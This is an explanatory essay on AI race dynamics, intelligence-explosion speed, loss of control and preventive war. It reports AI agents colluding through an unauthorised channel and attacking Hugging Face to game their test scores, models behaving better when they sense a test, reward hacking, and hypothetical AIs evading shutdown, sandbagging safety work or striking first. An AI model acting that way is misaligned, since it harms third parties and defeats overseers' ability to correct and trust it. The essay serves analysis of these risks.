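| Risk from the most powerful version | What the leader does | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 per cent | Deploys the most powerful version | Deploys the most powerful version |
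| About 17 to 20 per cent | Deploys the weaker version | Waits |
| Above about 20 per cent | Waits | Waits |

Suppose safety researchers reduce the risk from 21 to 16 per cent. Both countries would have waited at 21 per cent, but at 16 per cent both deploy the most powerful version they have, which raises the chance that the race ends in disaster. People sometimes respond to other protection in the same way, for instance by driving faster in a safer car. Further research eventually helps, because once both countries are deploying the technology, each improvement makes a disaster less likely.

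This problem is less serious between bitter enemies, because they are more willing to deploy a dangerous system even without improvements. Stafford and colleagues are more worried about cases such as fully autonomous weapons, which major armies have held back from using partly for fear of killing civilians or starting a war by accident. A modest improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were good enough to use while they were still quite dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share their results until they had reduced the risk a lot, or could concentrate on making less powerful systems safer.

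Something similar may have happened with chatbots. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made language models more obedient, less offensive and so easier to sell. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 intensified commercial competition. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that its benefits for safety outweighed any acceleration it had caused.

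Safety research can also discover dangers. Stafford and colleagues assume that both countries already know how likely each version is to cause a disaster. If governments believe the risk is 10 per cent and researchers show that it is 25 per cent, the governments should become more cautious. The model therefore gives reason to be wary of half-finished protections, but not to stop testing AI for dangerous behaviour.

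### What AI companies have promised

Leading AI companies have written policies that say what they will do if their models become dangerous. Competition has affected at least two of these policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and would make no adjustment that meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm.

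If a rival has already released a system that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar one protects the public less than it would have before. But if every company relaxed its safeguards in response to rivals, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's clause shows that the company expected competition to affect its safeguards, though not that it has ever weakened them for that reason.

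Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 partly because they were worried about safety, made a larger change. In February 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, removed its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

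This is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. It is strong evidence that competition affects even a company with an unusual commitment to safety. But changing a promise does not necessarily mean changing behaviour. It may be more honest for a company to withdraw a pledge it no longer expects to keep, and Anthropic's new policy also committed it to publishing reports on its models' risks.

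### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both companies paused some of their work. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

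OpenAI stopped again in September, when another agent got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

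These pauses are hard to reconcile with the simplest model of a race, in which the leader takes no safety precautions when two teams are level. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had given OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models the same score, 53, on 7 September. Yet OpenAI paused within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

One likely reason for OpenAI's pause is that a short lead does little to decide the race between companies. OpenAI could fall behind for a few weeks and still catch up. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers in this position take much more care. If companies came to believe that the next few weeks would settle which of them dominated the industry, they might stop pausing.

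Another reason is that an accident is especially bad for the company that causes it. OpenAI faced a Senate investigation over the attack on Hugging Face, and customers may avoid a company whose agents break into other people's computers. In the basic models, a disaster hurts everyone equally, but Stafford and colleagues also examine disasters that mainly hurt whoever causes them. They find that competitors still cut corners in this case, but no longer have a reason to rush ahead to prevent a more reckless rival from causing a disaster first.

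The pauses also came after something had gone wrong. They show that companies will slow down when they can see a danger, but they are little evidence of how much care the companies would have taken beforehand without competitors. A company can neglect safety for months and then respond responsibly to the accident that follows, but a responsible response would not help after a disaster from which nobody could recover.

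### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal.

According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right". However, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

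This is how we would expect companies in a trust dilemma to respond. Letting in evaluators slows a company down relatively little, and two rivals quickly promised to do it. Deliberately slowing down alone would put a company much further behind, and Anthropic did not promise to do that. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, so this doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. Evaluators could eventually make an agreement easier by letting each company check what the others are doing.

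Companies might need a government to permit or require such an agreement, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back production. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Such rules might suit a company that had just delayed its own work, because its rivals would also have to obey them.

### From companies to states

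A government can solve part of the problem at home by requiring every developer to test its models for, say, three months, so that none loses ground to another by testing. Carmakers compete fiercely, but regulations prevent any of them from selling a cheaper car without brakes. Rendall and colleagues point out that this remedy is much harder to apply between states, because no authority can impose the same rule on both the United States and China.

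An international race can also undermine regulation at home. A law that slows every American company equally does not change which of them is ahead, but it could help Chinese companies catch up with all of them. The Trump administration and other critics of regulation already use this argument. A government that sees itself as a referee between its companies may regulate them strictly, but it may be less willing to do so if it sees itself as a competitor in the race.

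States are also likely to feel more enmity than companies do. OpenAI would lose money and prestige if Anthropic built AGI first, but its employees would hardly think this as bad as a disaster that could kill them. A government that fears conquest might come much closer to thinking defeat as bad as disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2, but if enmity is 0.8, its safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

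On the other hand, a government could reduce the number of competitors by merging its companies' projects. With enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, going from five well-informed teams to two lowers the risk in the table above from 67 to 42 per cent. But this comparison overstates the benefit of merging if the two governments are more hostile to each other than the five companies were.

The type of government may matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, because they tend to be more careful about casualties in war. In their model, a democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But the evidence from war may not apply to technology, and democracies have taken great risks with technology too. Stafford and colleagues cite a count of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil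 during the Second World War, when the armed forces were rapidly replacing their aircraft. They also note that President Eisenhower authorised commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew someone "down the chain of command" might do something foolish.

Governments can also classify their work. Secrecy might make a highly decisive race safer, because rivals who didn't know they were evenly matched would have less reason to cut corners. But secrecy also hides accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the leak as an example of a dangerous technology race, though they date it to 1982. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992.

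The attack on Hugging Face became public within days because Hugging Face is a private company and could announce it. In August METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation of what the agents had done. If the agents had belonged to a secret military project and attacked another secret system, outsiders might have learned nothing. Other developers would then have had no warning that their own agents could do the same.

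The managers of a secret project might have good reasons to pause after an accident, but their rival would not see the pause. OpenAI's competitors knew that it had stopped and could decide whether to slow down too. A government that paused a classified project would slow its own work without giving its rival any reason to do the same.

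## How capability gains can outpace human control

Even careful developers could lose control of AI if it improved faster than they could learn to manage it. People who expect this usually imagine an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that was better than people at all such work could design better machines. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, so the outcome depends on whether AI's growing research ability outweighs the growing difficulty.

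### A simple model of the feedback loop

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe this balance with a number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power stays fixed. If *r* is 2, total research has to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, for the software to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, so it takes only 1.41 / 2, or about 0.71, times as long. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling. Each doubling then takes four times as much research as the last and, with twice as many researchers,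 twice as long. In general:

length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 124 months |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 16 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 11 months |

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. On the bottom row, the formula implies an infinite number of doublings within 14 months, so it must stop being true at some point. Davidson and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits. They compare this to the human population, which took about 660 years to double after 1100, 140 years after 1760 and 40 years after 1960. More people produced more food and more ideas for producing it, but growth later slowed.

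Nobody knows *r* for AI research as a whole. Past gains in software efficiency imply values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimisation) and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and colleagues cite an overall estimate for AI of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top. They also cite a range of 0.5 to 2, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which allows for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

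Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, if people did nothing to slow it. They raise this to 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 per cent if robots build the chip factories too. These are rough judgements. Because factories take much longer to build than software takes to write, the route most likely to sustain acceleration would probably be the slowest to start.

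### How long each round takes

The formula treats progress as continuous, but a better AI can't help with research until somebody, or some other AI, has designed and trained it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of each cycle of improvement the generation time. Improving the software tools around a model takes seconds, a new training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes perhaps decades. Ord expects the very quick improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

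If each generation of AI takes at least a month, there can be no more than 12 in a year, however large each improvement is. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it could become infinite only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. He finds it more plausible that progress would speed up while AI took over the slow human steps, continue for a while at a steady but much faster rate, and level off near some limit.

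Even a one-time speedup would be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed never rose again, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. Ord also points out that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. And an AI with bad goals could deliberately pass them on to all its successors.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

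In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On their figures, *r* is about 1, and doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. Those 4.5 points must in turn double the amount of effective research, or the loop will fade. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

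Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than the company's best model of February 2025. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that its AI made them about four times as productive. That is an increase of about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, which would have required them to become nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

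So the loop does not yet seem to sustain itself. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may be contributing more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for 2025 models. Both figures come from companies describing their own products.

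In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". It may also be hard to tell when the loop passes the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the loop could begin to amplify itself before anybody noticed an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid even when the loop is not amplifying itself. For example, a company that buys ten times as many chips will probably build better AI even if its existing AI contributes nothing to the research.

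### The measured pace in 2026

METR, the testing organisation, estimates the length of task an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" was one hour for Anthropic's best model of February 2025. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected its estimates, lowering recent scores by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute are about four months.

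By May the test had nearly run out of difficult tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview and said it could not reliably measure longer ones. It is therefore hard to tell from this test whether progress sped up or slowed later in the year.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch put the rate at 14 points a year. On this measure, the pace has been steady since the 2024 increase, whereas an intelligence explosion should make it rise.

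Measures like these can also make progress look more or less dramatic than it is. Ord notes that chess computers' ratings have risen at a roughly constant rate, while their odds of beating any given player have risen exponentially. He adds that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test, which need not include creativity or learning from a few examples. Doubling the time horizon doubles one useful skill, but nobody knows how much more dangerous that makes an AI.

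### What speed does to safety work

Suppose researchers need 12 months to show that a method for controlling AI works, and they begin testing it on AI with a two-hour time horizon. If that horizon doubles every seven months, the method will have to control AI with a horizon of almost seven hours by the time they finish. If it doubles every four months, the horizon will be 16 hours.

A control method might still work as an AI becomes more capable. Disconnecting an AI from the internet should stop it from sending messages abroad whether its time horizon is two hours or 16, as long as it cannot find a way around the barrier. But a method that relies on people reading the AI's work gets harder to use as that work becomes longer and more complex.

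AI can also speed up safety research. If it makes safety research and other AI research both ten times faster, the method takes 1.2 months to validate and AI's abilities double every 0.4 months, so they still double three times during validation. If safety research becomes only three times faster while other AI research becomes ten times faster, validation takes four months and AI's abilities double ten times. If safety research speeds up more than other AI research, they double fewer than three times. A general speed-up is therefore less worrying than it sounds, but only if safety research speeds up at least as much as other AI research.

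Ord thinks work that creates risks would probably speed up more than work that reduces them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible reason, although they are not writing about safety in particular. They expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. Timing a program to see whether it runs faster is much easier than scoring whether an AI would still obey people once it could defy them. But some safety work does have clear answers, such as asking an AI to look for security holes or testing whether it can find a fault that researchers have hidden in a model.

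Developers would also have to trust the AI that did the safety research. If it had bad goals, it could deliberately do the work badly or hide what it found. Some precautions also depend on laws and public debate, which faster AI progress might not speed up. A law that takes two years to pass could still take two years if AI were improving ten times as fast.

### Why control may fail

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for doing what they want. But the reward only approximates their real aim. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game in which players earned points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. The developers had misspecified the goal. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI might fully understand what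 its designers meant and still pursue what they had rewarded.

An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an AI that was trained to collect a coin at the far end of each level of a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what an AI will do in a new situation.

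Testing may miss such faults, because the most advanced models often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained an OpenAI model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. In tests, its rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better, so the true improvement may be smaller.

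Mistakes like these are funny in a video game but dangerous in a very capable AI, because power, money and survival help with almost any goal. An AI that did not hate people might still harm them by using up resources they needed, or by stopping them from turning it off before it finished its work. It is uncertain how strong this tendency would be. Some philosophers suggest that a superintelligent AI would work out what is morally right, but Rendall and colleagues reply that it might understand morality and not care about it.

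An escaped superintelligence could be very difficult to switch off, because it might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to protect it. Lukas Gloor, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that an AI could send its own code and instructions to foreign governments that had little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that expected its rivals to accept such an offer might hesitate to shut down the original.

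People and AI could face a security dilemma. If people feared that an AI was about to become too strong to stop, they would have reason to shut it down early. If the AI expected this, it would have reason to act first. Each could have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of control took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed it had isolated from one another. METR's investigation found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's computers. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score the agents. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably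 carried it out.

This is good evidence that a misspecified goal can cause harm outside a laboratory. The agents apparently cared about their score and broke into a real company to learn more about it. The incident also shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developer has not approved, and that a leading company can take a week to find out what its own AI has done.

The incident provides much less evidence about superintelligence. OpenAI had set these agents to hack, so the surprise was their choice of target. No one has reported that they sought lasting power, and people contained them. The same fault would be more worrying in an AI that could resist containment, but we cannot judge from one incident how likely such an AI is or whether it would have the fault.

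The incident can also be read optimistically, since OpenAI discovered a weakness while its agents were still fairly easy to stop, and it paused some of its work. Developers can learn from such accidents if AI improves in small steps. If they went straight from harmless models to ones that nobody could stop, they might never get a warning like this.

### Bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself as quickly as believers in an intelligence explosion expect. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he points out that good ideas become harder to find and that a single slow step can hold back a whole process. Rendall and colleagues list the paper among what might be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion.

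Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows quickly enough. There is plenty of evidence that ideas do get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only slightly more than four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. This implies an *r* of about 5, which is above 1 and close to the figure that Davidson and colleagues cite for hardware research before they adjust it for the share of human work.

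Data seem to offer stronger grounds than theory for disputing the argument that slow steps limit AI progress. Suppose half the computing power needed to build an AI goes to steps that AI can improve and half to steps that it can't. Even if the first half fell to nothing, the process would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments. If AI researchers need to run as many experiments as human researchers do, a million of them would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

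So far AI may have done mostly the easy parts of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. It notes that several observers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, thought agents were picking only low-hanging fruit. That was in April 2026, and it may not be true of later models. Local opposition to data centres is another obstacle. In the US, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of the year.

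Bottlenecks make an endless explosion unlikely, but people could lose control of AI long before progress reached its limit. Even a one-year growth spurt could outpace safety research. METR's note, written by two economists, considers many of the same bottlenecks and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Whether superintelligence is too vague an idea

James Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect a particular threat, since people before modern medicine also feared many things that did not exist.

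Fearon's objection is strongest against confident claims about what a superintelligence would do. It is weaker against the claim that people might lose control of very capable AI, because losing control does not require an AI with godlike powers. The AI might need only to be better than its developers at finding security holes, copying itself and hiding its actions. Researchers can test each of these skills without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

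### What experts expect

Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at nearly all tasks.

The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 per cent. When the survey asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10 per cent. The specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one, so the difference shows how much the answers depend on wording. Still, many of the people who build AI thought the risk was serious.

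More recent forecasts focus on speed. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled general forecasters put the chance at 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts cover different events, so the higher number is not evidence that experts have become more worried. Anthropic is also trying to automate its own research, which gives Clark both better information and a reason to expect success.

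### The risk that racing adds

The survey had no question about how much of the danger comes from racing. Suppose the chance of losing control is 5 per cent if developers proceed slowly and 8 per cent if countries race. The race then adds 3 percentage points, and the other 5 would remain even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely. Only the 3 points count as an argument against racing, though the other 5 may be a separate reason to wait much longer before building ASI, or not to build it at all.

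How much danger a race adds depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even hurried developers will manage it. If nobody can ever solve it, slow developers will fail too, and a race only brings the disaster forward. Racing makes the most difference if people can solve the problem but need more time than a race would give them. For instance, if they need five years of safety research and a race leaves them two, the race could cause the disaster.

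If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, 1.3 more doublings occur during the year it takes to validate a control method. Rivalry between states explains only part of the speed of AI progress. Companies would still compete for customers and investors if there were no tension between the United States and China. A national race might add to that speed with public money and chips, and it could also make governments reluctant to slow the feedback loop. Ord mentions monthly limits on improvement, pauses at certain levels of ability, and rules that keep people in real control of the research. Each would be easier to accept if the other country did the same.

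Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build ASI are also reasons to fear it, though they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of it. An ASI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. They think control would be most likely to fail during the very rapid progress that a decisive advantage requires. A supporter of racing who says that progress will be gradual enough to manage therefore gives up much of the case for hurrying. AI could improve very fast and still be easy to control, but there is little evidence for that so far, and a race would leave less time to gather it.

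## War to stop a rival from getting ahead

A government that expects to lose an AI race could try to stop its rival by force. Such a war would be preventive, because the attacker would be acting on what its rival might later do with power it does not yet have. By contrast, a state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its enemy is about to strike, perhaps within days. Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is the usual example. Egypt had massed troops near the border, and Israeli leaders said they expected an invasion, though historians dispute whether one was coming.

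Writers on AI often use "preemptive" and "preventive" interchangeably. Katzke and Futerman warn that China or Russia might make a "preemptive attack" on American data centres and chip factories, but the attack they describe is preventive, since it would aim to stop an ASI that did not exist yet. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but few accept a right to attack a country because it may become a threat later. A state that strikes preemptively also thinks war is coming anyway, but in starting a preventive war it gives up a peace that might have lasted for years.

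### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. States may hide or exaggerate their strength and determination, which makes it hard to agree on what each could win. Or they may see a deal that both would like but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

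The second reason is the commitment problem, which is most serious when one state is rising quickly. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court will enforce the promise, and by then its rival will be too weak to do so. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its word. The declining state foresees this and goes to war while it still has the strength.

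Suppose two states want a prize that is worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps it for both. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 now and 0.1 later, and a war costs each side 0.1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1

If the declining state waits, its rival can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the declining state could expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so its rival has no reason to give it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, and the declining state attacks.

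The rising state can expect 0.4 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.7, from the war, so the two states get 1.8 between them when they could have shared 2. Both would prefer to war a deal that gave the declining state the whole prize in the first period and a fifth of it in the second. But the rising state would keep everything when the second period came.

Small changes to the numbers can prevent the war.

| | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
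|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chance of winning falls only to 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| War costs 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| War costs 10 | −8.8 | 1.0 |

A state that declines slowly will still be strong enough later to insist on a share of the prize. With the original costs, it attacks only if its later chance of winning is below 0.2. An AI that made one country a little stronger every year would therefore be much less likely to cause a preventive war than one that transformed the balance of power in a few months.

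The last row represents a nuclear war, which would be so destructive that the declining state would do better to give up the prize in both periods than to fight for it.

### Why a nuclear power might still attack

An attacker might hope that its enemy would not use nuclear weapons. Suppose the harm from the war is 0.1 if it stays limited and 10 if it becomes nuclear. Fighting now is better than waiting only if the average harm is below 0.2, which means the chance of nuclear war must be below about 1 per cent. Few leaders could be that confident that a nuclear power would hold back after being bombed.

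But a state that fell behind in AI might expect to lose its independence as well as the prize. If it counts this as a loss of 5, half as bad as a nuclear war, waiting is worth at most 1 − 5, or −4. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5, or −0.8, before subtracting the harm done by the war itself. The state would now fight if it expected that harm to average less than 3.2, so it would accept up to a 31 per cent chance of nuclear war. This exaggerates the case for attacking, because it assumes that the winner of a nuclear war could still enjoy the prize. Even so, fear of domination can lead a state to accept a risk that it would not run for an ordinary gain.

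The commitment problem can also explain pre-emptive attacks. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's argument, when striking first gives an advantage, a state that holds back lets its opponent have that advantage, which is equivalent to a large and sudden loss of power. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that a theory of war should also explain how fighting leads to peace. Their objection matters for AI because a rival whose data centres are destroyed can start rising again if its engineers' knowledge survives, and the attacker then has the same reason for war as before.

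Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might remedy this by helping countries make binding commitments. For example, a state might hand some decisions to a system that both sides had inspected. But the declining state needs the commitment before its rival finishes building the AI, and the dangerous period might be over by the time such a system exists.

### Declining powers in history

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that strong states usually start major wars because they fear a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany in 1914 is one of his main examples. It had the best army in Europe, but Russia was growing fast and planned to have a much larger army by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted to fight while Germany could still win. Copeland also argues that when only two great powers exist, even the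 weaker one may attack, because it has only one serious opponent to defeat.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But a list of wars leaves out the powers that declined peacefully. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900, and the Soviet Union lost its empire in Eastern Europe in 1989 without attacking anyone to save it. Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the Soviet decline peaceful, since Soviet leaders could retreat without expecting an invasion. They could not have counted on that if their rival had been building something that could disarm them.

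Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak, rising states have started wars too, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Fearon's and Powell's theories do not predict this, because a rising state should want peace while it gets stronger. But it isn't always obvious which state is rising. Germany had rearmed faster than its neighbours by 1939, but Hitler feared that they would soon catch up. The United States might likewise be ahead in AI and still see itself as declining.

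Monteiro and Debs also object that economic growth very rarely shifts power both greatly and quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary competition between the United States and China will lead to a preventive war. The objection is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, which would be the kind of large, rapid shift that is dangerous according to the theory.

### Two nuclear programmes

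States have considered attacking nuclear programmes for much the same reasons they might attack an AI project. In 1963 President Kennedy was alarmed that China would soon have an atomic bomb. In July his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials studied sabotage, air strikes and raids by troops from Taiwan.

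In an April 1964 study, Robert Johnson of the State Department advised against attacking China's nuclear installations. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. He also doubted that the United States could find every important installation, so even a successful raid might only delay the bomb. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that time. China tested one on 16 October.

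American intelligence had been partly right. Satellites had photographed the test site, and analysts recognised what it was for. But they did not realise that China had enough material for a bomb, so they could not tell how much time was left. An estimate in August said that a test was unlikely before the end of the year.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli leaders believed Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought that a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein could destroy Israel, so the risks of a single air raid seemed small by comparison. Israel also had to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterward could have spread radiation over Baghdad.

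Osirak was an unusually easy target because it was one large building in a known place, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Iraqi army was busy fighting Iran. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States briefly delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered, but Iraq did not start a war over it.

The raid may not have made Israel safer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid led Saddam to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites that foreign governments mostly did not know about, and made considerable progress before the Gulf War of 1991 stopped the work. A country that lost its largest AI data centres might likewise spread its work over many hidden sites.

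In 1964 the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear program, even though it was far stronger than China. Israel and the United States have since bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. Israel attacked because it thought its survival was at stake and expected little retaliation. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project could involve similar fears, but the target country would have nuclear weapons.

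### RAND's study of preventive attack

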